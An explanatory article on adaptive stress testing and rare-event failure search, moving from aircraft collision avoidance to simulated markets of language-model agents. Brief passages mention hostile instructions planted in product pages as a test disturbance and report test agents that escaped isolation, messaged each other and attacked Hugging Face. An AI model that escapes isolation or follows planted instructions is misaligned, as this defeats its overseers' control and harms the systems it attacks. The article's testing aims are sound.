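# Adaptive stress testing and rare-event search for failures in simulation

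## What it means to search a simulation for rare failures

Engineers test aircraft software, driverless cars and power grids in simulation because causing real failures would endanger people. Mature designs rarely fail, so ordinary simulation, which samples realistic conditions at random, may take thousands or millions of runs to find each failure. Rare-event search methods look for failures deliberately. An algorithm chooses which disturbances to introduce into the simulation and uses the results to decide what to try next.

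Researchers first developed these methods to test single machines, or a few machines at a time. They have recently begun to simulate populations of AI agents that trade and exchange messages, and such a population can fail even when each agent does what its owner asked. Whether the methods still work there depends a good deal on exactly what the search is meant to find.

### One aircraft encounter

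Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby traffic and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb or descend. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) simulated meetings between two aircraft that both carried a prototype of ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the system in service since 1993.

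Their simulator advances one second at a time. At each step it computes what the sensors report, passes that to the collision avoidance software, has a model pilot respond to any advice, and moves both aircraft. The software is the *system under test*, whose failures the testers are looking for. A *disturbance* is anything the search may vary, which here means the changes of speed, climb rate and heading that pilots make when no advice overrides them. A *disturbance model* describes how likely each disturbance is in real operation. Lee and colleagues took theirs from a statistical model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory fitted to radar records of the whole national airspace. A *trajectory* is one complete run, with its sequence of states and disturbances. The *failure event* is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

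One failure found in simulation lasts 36 seconds. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, advises the pilot of the first aircraft to climb. The simulated pilots take five seconds to react to a first advisory, and in that time the two aircraft cross in altitude, so the first aircraft starts its climb from below the second. ACAS X then reverses its advice, but the pilot takes another three seconds to react to the change, which is too late to prevent the failure.

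Throughout those 36 seconds, the software followed its logic and the pilots complied perfectly after a normal delay. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues had already described the same encounter in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and pointed to two more contributing factors: the aircraft were turning towards each other, and the first had made two vertical manoeuvres before the system gave any advice. The researchers saw very few collisions with a single cause.

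They also couldn't see inside ACAS X, which came as a compiled file that they could only start and step forward. This is *black-box testing*, which requires only the ability to feed in disturbances and observe the output. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) count a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By that definition, a large language model is a black box even to someone who has all its weights.

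### A market of 100 purchasing agents

A simulated market can take the place of the two aircraft. One hundred purchasing agents, each a language model with a budget and a shopping list, order the same few goods from simulated suppliers. A run lasts 50 steps. At each step, every agent reads a shared price feed and its messages from other agents, then orders, waits or sends messages. Suppliers raise their prices when orders pile up. Many AI agents that interact through messages, markets, shared tools or shared data form an *agent ecosystem*, and here the system under test is the whole population of agents.

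Suppose ten kinds of disturbance can affect an agent at any step. It may read a wrong price, a stale one or none. Its order may fail or go through twice. A message may arrive late, get lost or be false. A supplier's product page may contain a hidden hostile instruction, and the agent may lose its memory of earlier steps. As a crude first definition, a failure occurs when the price of some good reaches three times its opening level.

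One agent might receive a false message about a shortage, order early and warn the others. Their orders would push the price up, the feed would show the rise, and agents that had ignored the warning would take it as confirmed. Every agent may have stayed within its budget and instructions. This would be a *systemic failure*, a failure of the population as a whole, and its spread from agent to agent is a *cascade*.

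This market is invented, but similar ones exist. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the agents that represent them, and buy. Its developers fill it with synthetic customers and firms to measure economic welfare and how easily the agents can be manipulated. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025) describes a market for data with language models as buyers and sellers. Its developers concede that data markets, unlike financial ones, have no established statistical regularities or benchmarks to compare a simulation with. This matters for any search because the aircraft simulator's model of a normal pilot is based on a large body of radar data, while the builders of a market of language models have no such record to start from.

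### Three tasks

Write $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \ldots, x_T)$ for the disturbances in a run of $T$ steps, $p(\mathbf{x})$ for the probability that the disturbance model gives them, $f(\mathbf{x})$ for the trajectory that results, and $F$ for the failure event. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. (They speak of violating a safety property, and $F$ is then the set of trajectories that violate it.)

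*Falsification* asks for any disturbances that make the system fail:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \in F.$$

The *most likely failure* is the failing trajectory with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to } f(\mathbf{x}) \in F.$$

The *failure probability* is the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in failure:

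$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \in F\}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the run fails and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the long-run share of runs that fail. This notation also requires the same disturbances to always produce the same trajectory. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so in the market either the simulator must fix the random seed or the models' random choices must count as disturbances too.

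The tasks can come apart. Suppose, absurdly, that only seven trajectories of the market were possible:

| Trajectory | What happens | Probability | Price triples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No disturbance | 0.960000 | No |
| B | One agent's order fails and it tries again | 0.038999 | No |
| C | Agent 12 reads a price ten times too high and tells the others | 0.000400 | Yes |
| D | Agent 7 receives a false message about a shortage | 0.000200 | Yes |
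| E | Agent 31 receives the same false message | 0.000200 | Yes |
| F | Agent 88 receives the same false message | 0.000200 | Yes |
| G | A hostile instruction reaches all 100 agents in the same step | 0.000001 | Yes |

For falsification, C, D, E, F and G are equally good answers. A search that ignores probability could easily return G, since hitting a system with everything at once is a fairly reliable way to break it. Lee and colleagues make the same point about driving. You learn little from finding that a collision is possible, since an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. The most likely failure is C. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities in the last five rows, 0.001001, or about one run in a thousand.

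C makes up only 40% of that total. If the developers repaired it, the market would still fail in about six runs out of 10,000, and falsification would succeed as easily as before. D, E and F are one weakness in three places, and together they are more probable than C, but a search for the single most likely trajectory cannot add up their probabilities. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* makes the related criticism that sampling methods return example failures without any general description of what they have in common.

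An aircraft's climb rate can take any value in a range, so here $p(\mathbf{x})$ is a probability density. The 36-second encounter has a density of $5.3 \cdot 10^{-18}$, which can be used to rank it against other encounters but does not directly measure how often it happens.

The last two tasks also depend heavily on the disturbance model, so a failure probability is close to meaningless unless that model is stated. Lee and colleagues reproduce official results for one version of ACAS X on several sets of simulated encounters. For the same software, the chance of a near mid-air collision was $1.744 \cdot 10^{-4}$ per encounter on one set and $1.873 \cdot 10^{-2}$, about a hundred times higher, on another.

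### What plain sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate $P_{\text{fail}}$ is plain Monte Carlo: draw $N$ runs from the disturbance model, count the $n$ failures, and report $n/N$. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability $p$, so the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

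The expected number of failures is $Np$, so an error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. Kahn and Mann, in *Monte Carlo* (1957), used the example of throwing a total of three with two dice, which has a probability of 1/18. By the formula, a 10% error takes 1,700 throws. For a failure with probability $10^{-5}$, it takes about 10 million runs. Kahn and Mann also point out that cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs.

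If each run fails with probability $p$, it takes about $1/p$ runs on average to see one failure. The lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) call this problem the "curse of rarity". With $p = 10^{-5}$, 100,000 runs still have a 37% chance of producing no failures.

Conventional sampling is only just feasible in aviation. The lower of the two ACAS X figures came from 5,956,128 simulated encounters. If each encounter counted equally, about 1,040 of them ended in a near mid-air collision, which gives a relative error of roughly 3%. Even so, Lee and colleagues judged in 2015 that conventional sampling would need an extremely large number of simulations to produce a useful collection of failures to study.

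One run of the market simulation, with 100 agents and 50 steps, needs at least 5,000 calls to a language model, so 10 million runs need at least 50 billion. At a tenth of a cent per call, a single estimate would cost at least $50 million, and it would be out of date as soon as somebody changed the agents' instructions.

### How large the space is

There are too many possible disturbance sequences for a search to try them all. At each step, an agent meets either no disturbance or one of ten, which makes eleven possibilities. With 100 agents and 50 steps, there are 5,000 combinations of agent and step, and so $11^{5000}$ disturbance sequences, a number with 5,207 digits.

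That count overstates the difficulty somewhat, because in nearly all of those sequences most agents suffer some fault at most steps, which is unlikely under any reasonable disturbance model. But even if we count only runs in which a few agents go wrong, there are 161,700 ways to pick three faulty agents out of 100, and about 75 million ways to pick five. Each fault also has a kind and a time. If each of three agents suffers one disturbance, of any kind at any step, there are 500 options per agent and about $2 \cdot 10^{13}$ combinations in all. Trying them all at one run per second would take about 640,000 years.

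I'd be wary of reading too much into such counts, because a search may still succeed in a huge space if it can tell which runs come closer to failure. Two aircraft that miss each other by 600 feet are closer to failure than two that miss by 6,000, and a search can keep whatever made the gap shrink. A function that measures how close a run came to failure is called a *score function*. Lee and colleagues use the distance at closest approach. It's much less clear what to measure in the market, where prices might look calm in every run except the one in which they triple.

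### Searching and proving

In formal verification, an analyst writes a mathematical model of the system, then either runs a program that checks every state the model can reach (model checking) or tries to derive safety as a theorem. When this works, it proves that the model contains no failures, which falsification generally cannot do, however long it runs.

Formal methods are difficult to scale to systems like ACAS X. Before 2015, one group applied a model checker to ACAS X and another applied an automated theorem prover, but the model-checking group worked on a simplified version of the system. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the real software's many internal variables, which force formal methods to rely on approximate representations. If a theorem prover finds no proof, it also remains unknown whether the property holds.

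The gap is even wider for language models. Corso and colleagues note that analysts can verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but generally can't do this for networks with millions or billions of parameters. The market contains a hundred such networks, and its failures lie partly in the messages between them, so black-box search may be the only option for testing it.

A single failing run shows that the simulated system can fail, and anyone can replay the run. If the search finds no failure, Corso and colleagues claim only that confidence in the system increases with more sampling.

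### Where the methods came from

The sampling methods in this field came out of nuclear weapons work. Stanislaw Ulam conceived the Monte Carlo method in 1946, and its first use, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, was to calculate the paths of neutrons for the hydrogen bomb. Radiation shields then presented a clear case of the rare-event problem. A good shield stops nearly every particle, so a faithful simulation uses nearly all its computation on particles that never get through. Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, applied sampling to shields and looked for a compromise between many simple particle histories and fewer complicated ones. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, placed the general problem within mathematical statistics. In 1957, Kahn and Mann listed both importance sampling, which makes the rare event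 common and then corrects for the change, and splitting, which copies the particles that get furthest. They credited splitting to John von Neumann and Ulam.

The work on aircraft is much more recent. Testers of the older collision avoidance system had systematically varied a few parameters of head-on encounters, or had drawn encounters at random from a statistical model of the airspace. In 2015 Lee and colleagues instead let a reinforcement learning algorithm control the simulator's randomness and rewarded it for finding likely collisions, a method they named adaptive stress testing. *Algorithms for Validation*, a current textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification and the estimation of failure probabilities side by side, followed by formal methods.

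## Defining a systemic failure so that a search can find it

Searching for failures in a population of agents requires choosing a failure event and a score function. Corso and colleagues want the score to fall below a chosen threshold exactly when the run fails.

### Temporal logic and robustness

Engineers often write the rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its smallest formulas compare a quantity with a number. "Not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\land$) and "or" ($\lor$) combine them, and "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$) apply them to a stretch of time. Corso and colleagues write the rule against near mid-air collisions as

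$$\Box_{[0,\infty]}\; \neg\,(d_h < 500 \;\land\; d_v < 100),$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. At no time may both be below their limits.

If the formula can only be true or false, a search has little to go on. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example of a car that must stay below a speed of 120 for 30 seconds. Two drives may both obey the rule although one of them comes much closer to 120. *Robustness* replaces true and false with a number, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if the run breaks it. The calculation works from the inside of the formula outwards:

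| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| $x < c$ | $c - x$ |
| not A | the value of A with its sign flipped |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value A takes in the interval |
| eventually A | the largest value A takes in the interval |

When the aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet vertically, $d_h < 500$ has the value 200 and $d_v < 100$ has the value −50. "And" keeps the smaller value, −50, and "not" changes its sign to give 50, or directly, $\max(300-500,\ 150-100) = 50$. The rule holds by 50 feet because the aircraft are already too close horizontally, and losing more than 50 feet of vertical separation would make this a failure. "Always" takes the smallest such value over the whole encounter, which a search tries to push below zero.

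Robustness works badly when the quantities in a formula differ greatly in size. Zhang and colleagues consider the rule that whenever a car's engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute, its speed must exceed 20. At each instant the robustness is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. The engine term can be in the thousands while the speed term is in the tens, so one can hide the other. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour makes this worse, although nothing about the car has changed. The collision rule has the same problem in a milder form. If two aircraft get no closer than 6,000 feet horizontally, the robustness is 5,500 whether they are at the same altitude at that moment or 5,600 feet apart vertically, so bringing them level does not lower the robustness.

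Dividing each quantity by its usual range helps, but Corso and colleagues note that testers may not know the range beforehand. Zhang and colleagues instead have the algorithm try to break one half of the rule at a time and devote more runs to whichever half yields progress. In their experiments, changing the units had almost no effect on this method. It also outperformed Breach, an established falsification tool, on benchmarks that suffer little from the problem.

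### A bank run among language models

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn organisations that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, measured how severe such failures can be in a simulation called FRAIL.

In FRAIL's bank-run game, fifteen language models each play a depositor at the same bank. In each of twelve rounds, every depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator draws the decision from it. The bank owes its depositors 15 units and holds 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets. The assets return 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if sold early. A depositor gets 1 per unit by withdrawing and 1.114 by waiting, provided the bank survives. The bank fails if it can't pay a withdrawal,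 or if its cash plus the final value of its assets falls below what it owes.

The solvency test also gives a graded signal, the margin by which the bank passes. With one unit per depositor, the published parameters give a starting margin of 1.46. The first withdrawal raises it to 1.58, because the bank pays out 1 in cash and cancels a promise of 1.114. After that the bank has to sell assets at a loss, and the ninth withdrawal makes the margin negative. The six remaining depositors would then get about 0.82 each, so a depositor who expects nine others to leave does better by leaving too. Because the margin rises at first, a search that added one withdrawal at a time and used the margin as its guide would initially be steered away from the failure.

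Fu and colleagues tested seven models, running five episodes per model in each condition with the same model in every role. No agent was told to destabilise the bank, and the bank could have paid everyone in full if every depositor had stayed. It failed in 77% of the baseline episodes, in which depositors could not communicate or make commitments. In a second game, where creditors decide whether to renew loans to a borrower, 83% of baseline episodes ended in default.

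One of the three remedies tested let depositors form a coalition. Joining locked a member's deposit until the member gave notice and completed an exit, and members could see who else had joined and how much the coalition had committed. With this mechanism the bank failed in 26% of episodes. It survived only one of the ten episodes played by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, but all 25 played by the other five models. Timing also seems to matter. Across the mechanisms, episodes in which agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, against 37% when they committed 10% or less. Early commitment might therefore be a usable score, although the comparison doesn't show that it caused the success.

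These rates depend on how the experimenters set up the game. They chose parameters near the point where coordination decides the outcome, and they reminded depositors in the prompt that heavy withdrawals may indicate elevated risk, which is a fairly strong nudge. But when they gave the bank more cash and better assets, it still survived only 3 of 20 baseline episodes with a subset of four models. They say their results are not forecasts of real crises. A failure that occurs in 77% of runs needs no rare-event search, because plain sampling finds it almost at once. FRAIL's way of defining a failure, from the bank's accounts and without judging whether any depositor behaved badly, carries over to rarer failures.

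### Five measures for the market

The market of 100 purchasing agents has no single balance sheet, so its testers must choose among several measures of systemic failure. Suppose every good costs its supplier 10 to make. The limits below are arbitrary, but each one defines a failure precisely enough to compute a robustness value.

| Measure | The market fails if | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents halted | more than 30 agents have stopped ordering | 30 − the largest number halted at once |
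| Size of cascade | one fault changes the orders of more than 20 other agents | 20 − the number of other agents affected |
| Loss of welfare | buyers and suppliers together get less than half of the best possible gain | the share achieved − 0.5 |
| Price far from value | any good sells for more than 30 | 30 − the highest price |
| Inability to recover | a price stays above 15 for eleven steps in a row | 15 − the lowest price in the worst stretch of eleven steps |

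A measure based on the count of halted agents barely varies between runs. If each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of halting during a run, the measure is exactly 30 in about 90% of runs and 29 in another 9%, which gives a search almost nothing to follow. A quantity that changes before an agent halts would guide the search better. If agents halt after five failed orders in a row, for example, the testers could track the length of those streaks. The count also misses the panic buying described earlier, in which no agent halts.

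Measuring cascade size takes a lot of computation. To show that a fault changed an agent's orders, testers have to rerun the market without the fault, holding the models' random choices fixed, and compare the two runs. The measured size rises agent by agent while the cascade is small, but it can jump from a handful of agents to nearly all of them if each agent gives way once enough of its neighbours have. Cascade size also misses failures that don't spread, such as a hostile instruction that reaches all 100 agents in the same step. Reid and colleagues describe a related danger, monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

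Welfare, the sum of everyone's gains, changes a little with almost every order, so it usually gives a gradient. Fu and colleagues scale it from 0 for the worst total the game allows to 1 for the best. But welfare may be higher in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. In FRAIL's crowdfunding game, a project launches only if fifteen backers pledge at least 14 units between them. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to launch the project in all five baseline episodes and averaged 0.630 on the welfare scale. When the founder could pay backers to commit, the project launched all five times, but welfare fell to 0.588. Backers of unlaunched projects get refunds and earn interest, so a failed launch is less harmful than it sounds. Total welfare also doesn't show who bears the loss. In the market, the testers would also have to decide how much each purchase is worth to the agent's owner.

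Prices move continuously and give a gradient over much of their range. But if they rise sharply only after a certain number of agents panic, all the runs short of that point may look equally calm. The measure also needs a value to compare the price with. The simulator's builders know the cost of 10 because they set it, but nobody knows the true value of most things in a real market. The measure would also miss a market in which agents stop ordering altogether, because the price would stay steady.

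Recovery needs a deadline. Corso and colleagues distinguish a safety property, which a single bad run can refute, from a liveness property such as "the price eventually comes back", which takes a formal argument to refute because the price might still come back after the run stops. With a deadline of ten steps, the rule becomes a safety property:

$$\Box_{[1,40]}\,\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,(\text{price} \le 15).$$

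The standard robustness value doesn't show a search when a recovery is close to taking too long. Suppose the price jumps from 10 to 16, stays there for ten steps and falls back to 10. The robustness is 5, the same as if the price had never moved. If the price stays up for one more step, the robustness drops to −1. The run gets closer to failure with each step the price stays up, but the formula measures distance in price, not time. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) adds averaged versions of the temporal operators to the logic. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) defines a robustness that covers changes in value and timing jointly. Either seems to fit recovery better than the standard definition.

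### Hard cases

If the agents can resell what they have bought, a price crash can be correct. Suppose a supplier truthfully announces that one of its goods is a fire hazard, ninety agents sell, and the price falls from 10 to 2. This would count as a failure under a rule against large cascades, or under one that compares the price with its opening level, but the sellers were right because the good is now worth less. The rule has to compare the price with the good's current value, so the simulator must lower that value whenever it introduces true bad news.

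In an awkward variant, one agent checks the announcement and the other 89 copy it. They reach the right answer, but copying would have served them badly if the announcement had been false. Reid and colleagues call this tendency conformity bias. It seems better to test for it by running the market with a false announcement than to broaden the failure event to include a correct outcome.

Harm spread thinly across many users creates a different problem. In a larger market, the agents' behaviour might cost each of 10,000 users two dollars. A rule that no user may lose more than 50 dollars would hold with a margin of 48 dollars, the same as if only one user had lost two dollars, because the formula keeps only the worst case. A 5,000-dollar limit on total losses would catch this 20,000-dollar loss, but on its own it would let a single user lose 4,000. The rule needs both conditions, which brings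 back the scale problem. The individual margin can never exceed 50 dollars, so the total doesn't affect the combined margin until it is within 50 dollars of its limit.

Testers do not list every failure in advance. In July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 test agents that OpenAI had tried to keep isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI later said some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A rule against messages between agents is easy to write, but a tester who assumes that the isolation will hold has no reason to write one, or to define any other failure event that involves several agents at once.

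### What the objective leaves out

That incident supports a general argument against relying on search. The algorithm receives only each run's score, so it treats two runs with the same score alike, however different they are, and concentrates on areas where the score improves. If the score doesn't reflect a failure, the search will find it only by accident, and perhaps less often than plain sampling would. Methods that learn the shape of a failure region from data have the same problem if they start with runs that some rule has already labelled as failures.

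Testers can respond by using several objectives and keeping the worst runs on each. This helps, and the five measures above overlap less than one might expect, but someone still has to think of each objective. In July 2025, Reid and colleagues published a careful list of six failure modes, including conformity bias and monoculture collapse, and chose to focus more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones. None of the six describes isolated agents finding a way to communicate, as happened a year later.

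Anomaly detection doesn't require a definition of failure, because it flags any simulation run that looks unlike the rest. But a search deliberately introduces unusual disturbances, so many of its runs look odd for harmless reasons. Detection also fails when failure is the usual outcome. In FRAIL's baseline bank runs, for example, a detector would flag the episodes in which the bank survived.

Human reviewers can recognise a failure they had never imagined, but they can't read much. At 100 words per model call, one run of the market comes to half a million words. Reviewers probably do best with a small mixture of runs that scored badly, runs that a detector flagged and runs drawn at random. Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations with data from real use, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attacks by testers, while exposing the system to real consequences only gradually.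 These methods don't guarantee that somebody will notice a failure nobody listed, but finding it no longer depends on one formula.

A search may also satisfy the objective without finding the failure its designers had in mind. Suppose the market's testers read the highest price from the shared feed. The search can put false prices on that feed, so it can post a price of 31 and meet the objective although no agent has paid more than 10. The testers can prevent this by using the prices that agents actually pay. The search might then find a supplier that sells its last item for 31 while the rest of the market trades normally, and the testers would have to add a minimum volume of sales.

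FRAIL contains a rule that a search for contract terms that keep the bank from failing could exploit. If the simulator can't read a depositor's reply, it records a withdrawal probability of zero, so a confused depositor is counted as one who won't withdraw. The search could therefore do well by making the terms unintelligible. Fu and colleagues log every correction of this kind, so checking the logs would reveal the problem.

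Constraints on the disturbances block some of these shortcuts. Corso and colleagues describe driving tests that penalise the search when the cars it controls break traffic laws, which stops it from causing a crash by reckless driving alone. For a market of AI agents, someone would have to write equivalent rules, and it is much less obvious what they should be.

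## Which disturbances are plausible

Traffic laws and similar rules only separate allowed disturbances from forbidden ones, so a search also needs a disturbance model to distinguish likely from unlikely disturbances among those allowed. Without one, the search can make nearly any system fail by applying all the allowed disturbances at once.

Fixing implausible failures also has drawbacks. In some of the near mid-air collisions that Lee and colleagues found for ACAS X, two aircraft fly level at different altitudes, and one suddenly accelerates towards the other just before they pass. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier, but it would then raise more alerts in ordinary traffic. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often pilots really fly like this.

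In software engineering, an *operational profile* describes how people will use a system and how often each kind of use occurs. A disturbance model is the part of the profile that covers whatever the search can vary.

### The encounter model

The model behind the ACAS X tests is among the best-founded disturbance models. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues built it from nine months of records from more than 120 radars (*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, 2008). Collisions are too rare to learn from. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. At that rate, the 24 million hours in the radar records would probably contain none. The model doesn't need collision data because it describes how aircraft turn, climb and change speed when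 they come close, and the simulation shows which combinations lead to failures.

A first filter flagged 5,156,995 possible encounters, of which 411,867 remained after the team removed poor data, formation flights, approaches to parallel runways and a few other categories. They described each encounter with sixteen variables, such as altitude, airspeed and the angle at which the aircraft approach each other. They linked these variables in a *Bayesian network*, a set of tables in which the probability of one variable depends on the values of a few others. To generate an encounter, a program draws an altitude band, then a class of airspace given that band, and so on. A second network gives each aircraft's climb rate and turn rate for the next second based on its current rates. If the program drew every variable independently, it would produce aircraft that climb steeply and turn hard at the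 same time, which real aircraft seldom do.

The model is least reliable for combinations that the radars rarely or never recorded. To avoid probabilities of zero, Kochenderfer and colleagues add one to every count in the tables. They had 7,718 encounters between 18,000 and 29,000 feet, none in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. All airspace at that height is Class A, but with the added counts the model puts one in 7,722 of its encounters there in Class B. This hardly affects an average over millions of runs, but a rare-event search concentrates on unlikely combinations, so it may return a failure that exists only because of the added counts.

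The model also covers only two aircraft at a time, nearly all of them with a pilot on board. Lee and colleagues therefore had to invent starting positions for their tests with three aircraft, which they placed at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the centre. They also concluded that the sudden manoeuvres described above are even rarer than the model predicts, because real pilots get a warning about nearby traffic before any advice to climb or descend, and the simulator left this warning out. Their simulated pilots always obey the advice after a fixed delay, which may instead understate the risk. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, built a response model from radar recordings, and warn that models which treat all encounters alike can underestimate the risk where pilots are unlikely to respond.

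### Densities and probabilities

Lee and colleagues assign the 36-second encounter a value of $5.3 \cdot 10^{-18}$, which they call an "unnormalized measure of likelihood". Like any density, this value depends on the units of the variables.

Suppose a pilot flies level with probability 0.5 and climbs at between 400 and 1,000 feet per minute with probability 0.3. Kochenderfer and colleagues spread the probability of a climb evenly over its range, so every climb rate in it has a density of $0.3/600 = 0.0005$ per foot per minute. They set the climb rate for level flight to exactly zero, so its 0.5 is an ordinary probability. When these values are multiplied together over a run, a second of level flight contributes a factor 1,000 times as large as a second of climbing, although it is less than twice as likely. Measuring climb rates in feet per second raises the density to 0.03 and lowers the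 ratio to about 17.

The same change of units can turn $5.3 \cdot 10^{-18}$ into a number above 1, which cannot be a probability. If that figure was computed from ten climb rates in feet per minute, converting them to feet per second would multiply it by $60^{10}$, or about $6 \cdot 10^{17}$, and give 3.2.

The ratio of two densities does mean something under the right conditions. For a small distance $\varepsilon$,

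$$\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{p(\mathbf{y})} \approx \frac{P(\text{a run within } \varepsilon \text{ of } \mathbf{x})}{P(\text{a run within } \varepsilon \text{ of } \mathbf{y})},$$

provided that both runs come from the same model and contain the same number of continuous values, measured in the same units. Runs of different lengths generally fail this test. Lee and colleagues report a 48-second encounter with a density of $6.5 \cdot 10^{-17}$, twelve times that of the 36-second one, and yet describe it as operationally very unlikely. One of the three-aircraft encounters has a density of $5.8 \cdot 10^{-7}$, but its starting positions are the invented ones, so the figure can't show that three-aircraft failures are more common.

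The plausibility of a failure also depends on where the run starts. Lee and colleagues fix the starting positions before each search and maximise the probability of the pilots' commands from there. One of their failures has a density of $4.3 \cdot 10^{-11}$ but begins in an unlikely configuration, and they doubt whether aircraft would generally reach it. To compare runs with different starts, testers have to include the probability of each start.

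In the market, most disturbances either happen or don't, so they have ordinary probabilities. Delays and false prices can take any value in a range, so mixing them with the other disturbances causes the same problem as with level flight and climbing. Testers can avoid it by rounding delays to whole steps and prices to whole cents.

### Base rates for a population of agents

Language-model agents have no equivalent of nine months of radar records, but the companies that run them keep logs. The table lists the minimum set of disturbances that a simulation of an agent ecosystem needs, with a possible source for the base rate of each.

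| Disturbance | Possible source of a base rate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Error codes in logs of tool calls | Errors increase with load, so the agents' own behaviour changes the rate |
| Delays | Time stamps on calls and messages | An average hides the rare long delays |
| Dropped or corrupted messages | A comparison of what agents sent with what others received | A false message in perfect form looks normal |
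| Reworded instructions | Samples of how different owners ask for the same purchase | Owners change their wording as they learn what works |
| Agents leaving | Records of crashes and of owners switching agents off | Agents may leave together, for instance when prices jump |
| Hostile agents | Fraud reports from existing online markets | Reports miss the attackers nobody caught |

Measuring the rate of ordinary faults takes fairly few runs. If one tool call in 100,000 fails, a million calls contain about ten failures, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%. A market of 100 agents, each making one call at each of 50 steps, produces a million calls in 200 runs.

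Researchers who lack such logs set the rates by hand. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) present a system that monitors a team of language-model agents and replaces those that fail. They tested it by shutting down each agent with a probability of 30%. In other tests, they corrupted each agent's prompt, or the output it sent to other agents, with a probability of 20%. They did this by shuffling the words, deleting 60% of them or replacing 60% with random characters. They also ensured that every run had at least one faulty agent.

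Shutdowns had a large effect. On tasks that involved writing a program with a graphical interface, an established five-agent team called MetaGPT passed 71% of the tests without faults and 7% with them, while MA-Mesh went from 75% to 71%. Fault rates this high are useful for comparing two designs because they give each team many faults to recover from, but they are little help in estimating how often either team would fail in use. If each of five agents has a 30% chance of shutting down, two or more shut down in 47% of runs. At a rate of 0.1%, this happens in about one run in 100,000. Testers can't predict performance at the 0.1% rate by scaling the average result at 30%, because the runs with several shutdowns may be the ones that go worst.

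### Agents that fail together

Lee, Kim and Woo draw the faults of each agent independently. Suppose the testers of the market do the same, and each of the 100 agents fails in 1% of runs. The probability that 20 or more fail in the same run is

$$\sum_{k=20}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{100-k} \approx 2.5 \cdot 10^{-20}.$$

At one run per second, the first such run would take over a trillion years on average to appear. But if all 100 agents use the same model provider, and that provider goes down in one run out of 1,000, the probability is about $10^{-3}$. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and a simulator that draws every fault independently will almost never produce one.

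Testers can detect the mistake by checking how often pairs of agents fail in the same run, but not from records of individual agents. If each agent fails on its own in 0.9% of runs and the provider goes down in 0.1%, an agent still fails in 1% of runs. With independent faults, two given agents would both fail in one run out of 10,000, but with the shared provider they do so about eleven times as often. Because an outage affects a whole run, each run gives only one observation, so testers would need about 10,000 runs to see ten outages, compared with 200 for the tool errors.

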